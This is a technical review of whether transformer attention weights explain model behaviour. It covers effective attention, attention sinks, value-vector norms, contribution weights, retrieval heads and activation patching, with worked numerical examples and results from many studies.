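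Another response is to remove the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues call what remains effective attention. In BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, raw and effective attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and grew less alike as inputs got longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the tokens that separate sentences, and this peak disappeared in effective attention.

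Effective attention can include negative weights, which are hard to show as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant whose weights add up to 1. These weights can still be negative, although the paper argues that they can't. For example, suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, 2 and 1 as their values, and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The method changes the weights to about 0.76, −0.09 and 0.33, which give the same output of 0.15. Even a unique set of weights would only determine which heatmap to draw, and the vectors being weighted would still mix information from several words.

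### Transformers that learn different attention for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2023) compared complete trained transformers, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights doesn't apply. The models had to predict the next bracket in Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The researchers limited the nesting depth. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. An obvious solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

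Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need a particular attention pattern to match brackets. They assumed that the first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then solve the task if the contributions of each matched pair cancel out, which they call the balance condition. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including one that gives every token the same weight. With equal weights, the matched pairs cancel, the unmatched opening brackets remain in the sum, and the small network after the attention step can use their depths to find the last one. A heatmap of this model would be a uniform block of colour and wouldn't show that the model was matching brackets.

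Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. The researchers trained small models with one head per layer, each of which predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. They compared the attention patterns of 40 models on a string of 16 brackets by adding up the squared differences between each pair of models' weights. The average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, nearly as large as the 2.85 for completely random patterns.

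The result depended heavily on the rest of the network. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it gave only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. They also say interpretable patterns can still emerge, though they may be uncommon. The models were tiny and trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, so little can be inferred from the numbers about how much freedom a large language model has. The proof does show that a model can perform a task without showing the structure of that task in its attention.

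### From small classifiers to large language models

The most striking results of 2019 came from tasks in which the answer was spread over the whole text. A film review can still be obviously negative without its most telling word. In a position test, one passage contains the answer, and if the answer is a random identifier, the model can't work it out from the rest of the input. Position tests are therefore closer to the diabetes notes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that shuffling the weights had a much larger effect on questions about CNN news articles, the most open-ended task in Jain and Wallace's study. The finding that weights hardly matter is therefore least likely to apply to the tests that produce position curves.

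The warning about mixed information applies better to transformers. By the later layers, the question's tokens may already contain the relevant information from the evidence, so a low attention weight on the evidence in those layers would not harm the answer.

Large models also agree with one another far more than the bracket models did, at least when their attention is averaged. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared 67 open models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. When the researchers averaged attention into one value per token, each model's values had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document. Profiles of individual heads correlated at only 0.37 between different architectures. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly reports that, in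 models that differed only in their random starting values, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training but in different places in the network.

Such agreement makes it unlikely that averaged attention is arbitrary, but it doesn't make it a faithful explanation. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the weight on words such as articles and prepositions by 16–24% in small generative models, with little overall benefit. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave Llama and Qwen models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how far the model moved towards "yes" or "no". Between pairs of models, average attention to a sentence in one explained a median of 90% of the variation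 in attention in the other, but a median of only 0.5% of the variation in how removing the sentence moved the other model's answer.

The second figure makes attention look worse than it is. Removing a sentence can push the answer in either direction, but attention weights have no direction, so they could match the size of every effect and still score badly. A direct measure of how far each removal moved the model's final vector also ignores direction, and its median was only 6.5%. Attention was also compared with effects in a different model, and the two models' effects matched each other only moderately, with a median of 40%. Two models can attend to the same sentences on average and still rely on different ones for their answers.

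## Value vectors and attention sinks: high weight with little effect

Because a head adds up value vectors multiplied by their attention weights, a token with a high weight adds little if its vector is short. Suppose a head divides its weight between two tokens:

| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

A heatmap would show nine times as much attention on token 1 as on token 2, but token 2 adds more than five times as much to the output. Such mismatches are common in large language models because the first token in the input often gets the most weight, and its value vector is usually very short.

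### Measuring weighted vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output so that every token has its own term:

output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

Here α is the attention weight, x is the vector that enters the head, and f(x) is the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. Each term αf(x) is one token's contribution, and they measured its length, or norm, ‖αf(x)‖.

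They applied this measure to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input starts with a special marker and has a separator after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that both of these, along with commas and periods, receive remarkably high weights. Their contributions were small when measured by norms, because tokens with high weights tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

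Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06). BERT reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, so a heatmap of the weights doesn't show the effect.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German counterpart. Measured against hand-made alignments, choosing the word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and choosing the one with the largest norm gave 25.0%. This shows that norms agree better with human judgement, but it is weaker evidence that they better reflect how the model uses its input.

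### How the first token becomes a sink

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies of attention sinks, the tokens that get a lot of attention but add little. In BERT the sinks are mostly markers, and in models that generate text from left to right they are usually the first token.

The common explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. Many heads do a narrow job, such as continuing a repeated phrase, that isn't needed at most tokens. Putting the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the current token's vector, whereas spreading it evenly would add an average of unrelated value vectors. The residual connection then carries the current token's vector past the layer nearly unchanged.

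The first token is well placed to become an attention sink. The causal mask lets every later token attend to it and prevents later text from changing its vectors. Many models also start every input with the same marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The short key still gets high scores because it points in a similar direction to the queries.

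Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, put the effect into a formula. If s is the weight on the first token and its value vector is zero, then:

output = (1 − s) × weighted average of the other value vectors

The average uses the other tokens' weights, rescaled to add up to 1. More weight on the sink makes the head's output smaller. At s = 0.95, the output is a twentieth of what it would be with no weight on the sink.

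To test whether the first token's value is dispensable, Fu and colleagues set it to zero in Qwen3-8B. Zeroing it only in heads that gave the token more than 0.75 of their weight on average barely changed the mean score on nine benchmarks, from 70.36 to 70.38. Zeroing it in every head lowered the mean to 64.10 and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 75.4 to 50.3. Fu and colleagues call the overall loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point drop on MMLU. The first token's value evidently matters in some heads with weaker sinks.

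### Heads that switch between active and dormant

Whether an attention head is active or dormant can depend on the text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024) found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in GitHub code but puts nearly all its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In the paper's example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

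*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that induction heads, which help a model continue repeated passages, look like pure sinks on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. When the input was a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, these heads put between 0.84 and 0.93 of their weight on the matching place in the first copy. A retrieval study that excludes heads because they look idle on ordinary text could therefore leave out the ones that do the retrieving.

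Attention weights are also an imperfect way to identify idle heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures on 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the output of the heads that a measure flagged, and they recorded accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. The length of a head's output, relative to others in its layer, identified inactive heads best in most models. Selecting heads by high weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive ones, partly because a head can divide its weight among several tokens with short vectors.

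Far more than 12% of heads have strong sinks. Barbero and colleagues report that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The two figures come from different tests, but a head can easily have a strong sink and still be needed, because it may have little effect at most tokens and be essential at a few. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found that removing one such head at a time barely affected MMLU, but this does not show that a model could work without all of them at once.

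### Why softmax leads to sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model cannot do some tasks without an attention sink. The task in the proof resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each input has a start marker and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero.

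In this task, a one-layer softmax model must output the average of the ordinary tokens at the trigger and zero at every other token. Its largest error can get close to zero only if, for almost all inputs, it puts nearly all its weight on the start marker at every token other than the trigger. A token has the same value vector whichever later token attends to it. If the model put much weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and it could not recover their average at the trigger. The marker is not part of the average, so its value vector can be zero without preventing the model from computing that average.

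ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not require the weights to add up to 1. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. Guo and colleagues had already seen sinks disappear from a similar toy task when they replaced softmax with ReLU.

The proof covers only models built entirely from attention layers with one head each, on one artificial task. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink at some token. Softmax may not be the only cause of sinks. Ran-Milo cites work that found none in Mamba-based models, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, using the weights implied by Mamba's formula.

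### The same stripe from a different mechanism

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the vertical stripe a sink leaves in a heatmap can come from two mechanisms. In a no-op, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

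A lemma in the paper shows how short a no-op sink's value vector must be. Suppose that the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, that the head's output is no longer than δ, and that its longest value vector has length M. Then the length of the sink's value vector is at most:

(δ + εM) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so they can cancel at most εM of what the sink adds, where M is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink has at least 0.95 of the weight, the output is no longer than 0.1 and M is 2, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.21. A head with a strong sink can therefore have a small output only if the sink's value vector is small, which an analyst can check directly.

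Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final vectors, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value changed them considerably. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero was disruptive. These tests used image models, which have no causal mask, so they don't show how common broadcasting is in language models. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, cites work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the model's output.

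### Whether sinks do useful work

A sink that adds nothing can still be useful, because it lets a head leave the tokens' vectors unchanged. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is why sinks exist. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers or over a long input, too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart.

They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they removed the start marker. They also expected larger models to have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their weight rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent with inputs of 128 tokens and common with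 longer ones.

The trends with model size and input length fit the argument, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that larger models have more specialised heads and longer inputs contain more irrelevant tokens. Removing the marker is also a drastic test. In one of the small models, it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. But that model had been trained only on inputs that began with the marker, so the missing sinks may not account for all of the increase. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink and worked normally.

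Software that discards old tokens to save memory provides further evidence that models depend on sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens are discarded, and that keeping four of them prevents this. Those tokens carry almost no meaning, but without them the heads have to put their attention weight on other tokens.

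### The peak at the start of a heatmap

Suppose a head gives the first of 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.70 and spreads the remaining 0.30 evenly over the others. A heatmap that divides the input into ten equal parts would show 0.73 for the first part and 0.03 for each of the others, although the head gives every token after the first the same weight. Such a peak may only reflect heads that contribute little to the output, even though it can seem to explain a position curve that is also high at the start.

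Leaving out the first token solves the problem in this example, but not always in real models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B the first few dozen tokens also attract weight unrelated to their content. They help keep the softmax's denominator in the range the model was trained with. Punctuation can act as a sink too, so idle heads can also produce peaks later in the input. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying such tokens by their combination of high weights and short value vectors.

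The start can also gain weight because a head fails to match the evidence. Suppose the exponentials of a head's scores are 10 for the first token, 30 for the evidence and 1 for everything else combined. The first token gets a weight of 0.24 and the evidence 0.73. If the evidence moves to the middle and its exponential falls to 3, the first token's weight rises to 0.71 and the evidence's falls to 0.21. The first token's score is the same in both cases, and its weight rises only because the query matches the evidence less well. A heatmap would make it look as if the start had drawn attention away from the middle.

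Comparing the attention mass on the same evidence at different positions leaves out the first token's weight, as long as the evidence doesn't include that token. The sinks may still matter for accuracy, since disrupting them changed the position curves of the small models that Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained. But we can't tell how much they matter from the height of the peak.

Some newer designs shrink the peak without necessarily changing how a model uses the start of its input. Fu and colleagues describe two. GPT-OSS adds a trained number to the softmax's denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Qwen3.5 multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A head whose gate is close to 0 contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights, so interpreting a heatmap of this model also requires the gate values. Like GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 has a trained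 sink, but its first token still receives substantial weight.

### Where norms mislead

Norms measure how long a contribution is and ignore its direction, so they miss vectors that cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that includes direction:

contribution weight = α × (length of v / length of o) × cos(angle between v and o)

Here v is the transformed value vector and o is the output. The contribution weights of all tokens add up to 1, and a negative weight means the token's contribution points away from the output. In this invented example, the output is (0.5, 0.5).

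| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Norm | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | (−5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B ranks second in importance by norm, but its effect is to cancel three quarters of A. C has a third of B's norm, yet it supplies all of the output's second number. In a long input, a distractor could cancel much of the evidence's contribution in the same way that B cancels A's.

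Direction made a large difference in Llama-3.1 8B. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying it by the vector's length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. The first token received 0.71 of the attention but made up only 0.14 of the contribution. (The paper prints exactly the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

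Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed the highest-ranked tokens by setting their value vectors to zero. With the sinks protected from removal, ranking tokens by contribution weight generally harmed predictions most in four models, ranking by norm harmed them less, and ranking by attention weight harmed them least. Without that protection, ranking by attention weight removed the sinks first, and the models broke down at once. A token with a small contribution weight can therefore still be indispensable.

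They think sinks are indispensable because their value vectors, though short, point partly opposite to those of other tokens. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add up to a noticeable push in one direction, and the sink cancels it. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1 8B, perplexity rose steadily. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that the value vector is dispensable in heads with strong sinks. But shrinking it throughout a layer also affects heads with weaker sinks, and the harm may occur there.

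Norms and contribution weights both describe the output of a head or a layer, not the model's answer. A short vector may affect later layers strongly while a long one has little or no effect. If the evidence adds a short vector in the one direction that a later layer uses to choose the answer, both measures can rank the evidence near the bottom.

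## Reading attention head by head and layer by layer

Measuring what a head adds to its layer's output does not show whether the model's answer depends on that head. To find out, researchers have to change the head and see whether the answer changes. To show that a head has a particular job, such as finding the evidence, they usually choose a pattern that such a head should show, score every head in the model for it, and then interfere with the highest-scoring heads and record how the output changes.

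### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the simplest intervention, researchers remove a head by replacing its output with zero or with its average. They compare the model's accuracy, or the probability it gives the right answer, with and without the head. If performance falls, the model needed the head for the task. The fall doesn't show what the head supplied, because removing a head that the model needs to read the question would also stop it from finding the evidence.

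Activation patching is more specific. The researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save a component's activations (the vectors it produces) from one run, and paste them into the other. Suppose two prompts contain the same sentence about a vault, but the code is 4821 in one and 7350 in the other. If pasting a head's output from the first run makes the model answer 4821 to the second prompt, the head was carrying information about the code. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, measured the effect as:

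patch effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers. Patching copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the gap is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching, the effect is 0.25. An effect of 1 would mean that patching this one component fully restored the clean run's gap.

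### Retrieval heads

Wenhao Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that find evidence in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer by repeating the sentence. By their definition, a head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the evidence while the model is writing the same token. Each head's score is:

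retrieval score = evidence tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the evidence

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, combining three hidden sentences, 20 input lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3–6% of heads met this threshold, and 45–73% scored zero.

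Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but a Llama 2 model with its retrieval heads masked produced a fluent recommendation to go to the beach instead. With fewer heads masked, models often recovered part of the sentence. Masking made little difference when a model answered directly from memory.

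The models also made mistakes with no heads masked. When they invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When they quoted the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place. These observations fit the idea that retrieval heads determine what the model finds, but unlike the masking results, they are correlations.

The score considers only the token to which a head gives its highest weight. A head that gives the first token 0.45 and the right evidence token 0.40 therefore scores zero, although it may contribute much of the evidence, while a head that gives the right token only 0.05 gets full credit if every other token receives less. The number of retrieval heads also depends on the threshold. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts every head with a score of at least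 0.01 as a retrieval head, a tenth of the original threshold.

Removing random heads is also a lenient comparison, since many heads are idle on any given input and random ones may come from different layers than the selected heads. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used a stricter control in a counting task, removing the same number of heads from each layer. Accuracy was 7% without the four selected heads and averaged 15% without the control heads. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also drew its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, masking the selected heads still did far more damage than masking the random ones.

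### Different tests find different heads

Copying a hidden sentence word for word is an unusual task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention the question gives to the evidence:

query-focused score = average attention mass on the evidence, over all tokens of the question

Calculating this score requires a label marking which passage is the evidence, but no answer from the model. When it was calculated on 70 questions about long chat histories, only eight of its top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also in the top 32 by the original score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the hidden-sentence test almost completely, while masking the original ones hurt performance much less, even though the original score was designed around that test.

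One possible reason is that the two scores measure different stages. Some heads may bring the evidence to the question's tokens before the answer begins, while others copy words during the answer. But the lists also vary between more similar methods. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) used a third scoring rule on the same Llama model. Its top eight heads included none of the top eight from the hidden-sentence test and only three of the top eight query-focused heads. A heatmap of "the retrieval heads" therefore depends on which scoring method the analyst used to find them.

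Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) scored heads by what they write as well as where they attend, in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. For each earlier token, they calculated:

φ = α × (u · Wv)

Here α is the attention weight, Wv is the value vector transformed by the output matrix, and u is the direction that raises the model's score for the right answer. The product is large only if the token's contribution points towards that answer. A head's score is the sum of these products over the evidence tokens minus the average sum over equally long stretches of other text.

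In their illustration, the right answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the evidence. Head B pushes the output strongly towards "Yuki", while head A writes nothing in that direction. A heatmap would still make head A look more important, because it gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 and head B gives it only 0.08.

The researchers tested the method on questions that share no words with the evidence. Qwen3-8B's answers initially scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct ones. Disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the new score reduced this to 0.000, while disabling the 50 ranked highest by the hidden-sentence score reduced it to 0.292. Disabling random heads never took it below 0.358. Disabling the heads chosen by the new score left the models' factual memory and arithmetic intact.

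Including the value vectors accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers made the same comparison between evidence and other text using only attention weights, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads found with attention weights alone did more damage than disabling the full method's top 20, leaving a score of 0.118 rather than 0.369. Attention weights can therefore be a good guide to which heads matter, but they are less reliable across models.

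### Training with retrieval heads switched off

If retrieval heads help models use long inputs, disabling them should produce bad answers that are useful as training examples. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tried this in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They copied a model, set the copy's retrieval heads to zero, and had both versions answer the same ordinary chat requests. They then trained the original to prefer its own answers to the copy's.

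This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the HELMET benchmark from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, although the training requests averaged only 64 tokens. Using copies with randomly chosen heads masked raised the score only to 47.04, and using copies with only non-retrieval heads masked raised it to 47.19. About two thirds of the gain therefore seems to depend on which heads the researchers masked.

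The result was weaker for Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, its score rose from 44.73 to 45.62 with retrieval heads masked and to 45.86 with random heads masked. At 8,000 tokens, random masking lowered its score by more than three points, whereas masking retrieval heads raised it slightly. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to Llama having its retrieval ability concentrated in fewer heads. But the training changes the whole network and the benchmark averages many tasks, so the gains don't show that the retrieval heads improved, or that the models got better at using the middle of the input.

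### How other heads compensate

As Kadem and Zheng pointed out, two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable. In an invented example, two heads each add 3 to the right answer's score and a wrong answer scores 2, so the right answer still wins if either head is removed alone.

| Heads removed | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
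| None | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Either one | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

If the model always gives the more probable answer, removing either head leaves accuracy unchanged. Only the drop in probability gives a warning.

Later heads can hide even the change in probability. A head computes its queries from vectors that earlier heads have updated, so removing an earlier head changes the later head's attention weights. If the later head now adds 2 to the right answer's score, the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. The ablation measures the effect that remains after the rest of the network has adjusted, which can be much smaller than the removed head's normal contribution.

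Wenhao Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as compensating for one another, because models could still find part of the hidden sentence after some of these heads were disabled. They found 12 heads in a Llama 2 model that were active in every test, while the weaker retrieval heads responded only to certain words or contexts. One would expect models to find part of the sentence if different heads copy different pieces, so this result doesn't show that the remaining heads did any more than before. To show that, researchers would need to compare the remaining heads' outputs before and after disabling the others.

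Gema and colleagues also advise treating their top heads as a group. When they patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten highest-scoring heads were among the ten with the largest effects. The damage from disabling 50 heads at once is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

### Whether retrieval heads miss evidence in the middle

Identifying every retrieval head would explain a position curve only if those heads worked less well on evidence in the middle of the input. The usual score can't show whether they do because it averages over positions.

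Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 pairs of random strings, asked for the partner of one string, and varied the position of the correct pair in the list. They measured the average attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of each pair.

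In the early layers, most of the attention went to the start or end of the list, regardless of where the correct pair was. From about the middle of the network onward, some of it went to the correct pair, wherever that was in the list. Averaged over all heads in layers 15 to 20, the correct pair received more attention when it was near the start or end of the list than when it was in the middle, and the difference grew as the list got longer.

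Such an average can dip even when the head that finds the evidence works equally well at every position, as the example of one useful head among eight showed. But Yu and colleagues also drew separate heatmaps for the heads in layer 15. Only some of these heads followed the right pair, and those heads also gave it much less attention when it was in the middle. Averaging over heads therefore probably did not create the whole dip. This evidence comes from only one layer of one model on one task, and the researchers identified possible retrieval heads by looking at heatmaps, not by using a retrieval score.

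Studies that measure selected heads more systematically have focused on variables other than position. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) selected the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in a short input, then tracked them in longer ones. The evidence appeared at random positions, but the paper doesn't report these heads' attention separately by position. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) followed six heads in one layer while increasing the number of documents. Their attention mass on the evidence fell from 0.824 to 0.0018. Six other heads in the layer were attention sinks, and including them would have hidden most of the fall. This result shows that a head's attention to evidence can fall sharply as documents are added, but not how it changes when only the evidence's position changes.

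A head's general preference for certain positions complicates the measurement. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, runs each input again with an uninformative question and subtracts the attention that the evidence receives in that run:

calibrated score = attention mass with the real question − attention mass with the uninformative question

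Suppose a head gives the evidence an attention weight of 0.30 at the end of the input and 0.10 in the middle, but 0.25 and 0.05 when the question is uninformative. The real question adds 0.05 in both places, so the head responds equally to the evidence's relevance, and the difference between the positions is a bias toward the end. This bias may still matter because the head adds value vectors in proportion to their full weights, so evidence at the end contributes three times as much if its value vectors are the same.

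*HeadMem* offers a way to test where such a preference comes from. It calculates scores from queries and keys before the rotation that encodes their positions, and processes the document in separate chunks of 4,096 tokens. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the 2,048 tokens selected using scores from 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for a standard keyword search. These heads can therefore often identify evidence by its content, without information about its position in the document. Comparing their scores with and without the rotation, for the same evidence at many positions, would show how much the positional encoding lowers the weights in the middle.

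### Importance by layer and position

A layer's importance for the prediction can vary with position in a different way from its attention weights. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured it directly in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They used a gradient-based measure called conductance, which estimates how much of the prediction passes through the vector at each position in a layer. For position s in layer ℓ, it is:

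C(ℓ, s) = Σ ∫ (∂f / ∂h) × (∂h / ∂α) dα

Here f is the score of the predicted next token, h is one number in the vector, and the sum runs over all the vector's numbers. The calculation starts with an input of zeros (α = 0) and gradually turns it into the real input (α = 1). At each step, it multiplies the change in h by how strongly f responds to h. If h rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 3 to f, the conductance of h is 6. The researchers then rescaled the values so that each layer's total was 1.

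To separate position from content, they moved a ten-word window through each text, one word at a time. Every word they counted appeared once at each of the ten positions, so differences between positions couldn't come from vocabulary. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on eight texts and one text with its words in random order. The results were almost identical across texts, including the scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99.

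If all positions mattered equally, the last two words would have 20% of the importance. They had about 30–40% in the early layers, and their share rose with depth until the last word had almost all the importance. The first two words had more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but this advantage was weak overall and faded with depth. The first token's importance for the prediction therefore did not match the heavy attention that later layers often give it.

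Recency can grow with depth even if deeper layers still use information from earlier words, because the last word's vector may already contain that information. After the last layer, all the importance must be in that vector, since the prediction depends on nothing else. Part of the trend must therefore reflect information moving to the last position, and conductance alone can't separate that from a real preference for recent words.

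The short windows also limit what this analysis shows about position curves. Rahimi and colleagues repeated it with 50-word windows on two texts and found a deeper dip in the middle, which they describe as consistent with "lost in the middle". But 50 words is a tiny fraction of a 20-document input, and the models were predicting the next word of a text, not looking for an answer. The study shows that position affects importance even without a long input or a retrieval task, but not how large the effect would be for a passage the model needs to answer a question.

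### Where attention and causal effects disagree

Konda's study compared attention with activation patching in a small transformer whose task is mathematically well understood. The transformer classifies elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, as having rank 0 or 1, which roughly means deciding whether the equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions. The input is a list of 128 numbers calculated from the equation, and the numbers at prime positions determine the others.

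Konda trained 50 such networks, which classified about 99% of curves correctly. Of the 200 first-layer heads, 198 attended more to prime positions than to the rest, as the mathematics would suggest. Konda then patched one position at a time between curves of different rank in a representative network. The table compares the effects with the attention weights in one first-layer head.

| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight |
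|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention in this head, while position 11 received the most attention of those listed but had little effect. The weights matched the general pattern, since seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime, but they didn't show which primes mattered most.

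The comparison would be stronger if it included the weights of all four heads in the layer, since another head might attend more to position 31. Information from that position could also reach the output indirectly, through other tokens in the second layer. Either possibility would make this head's heatmap incomplete without making its weights wrong.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in weights on layers instead of tokens. The study used a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that learned softmax weights for combining the outputs of earlier layers, instead of just adding them up. These routing weights appear to show directly which earlier layers each step uses.

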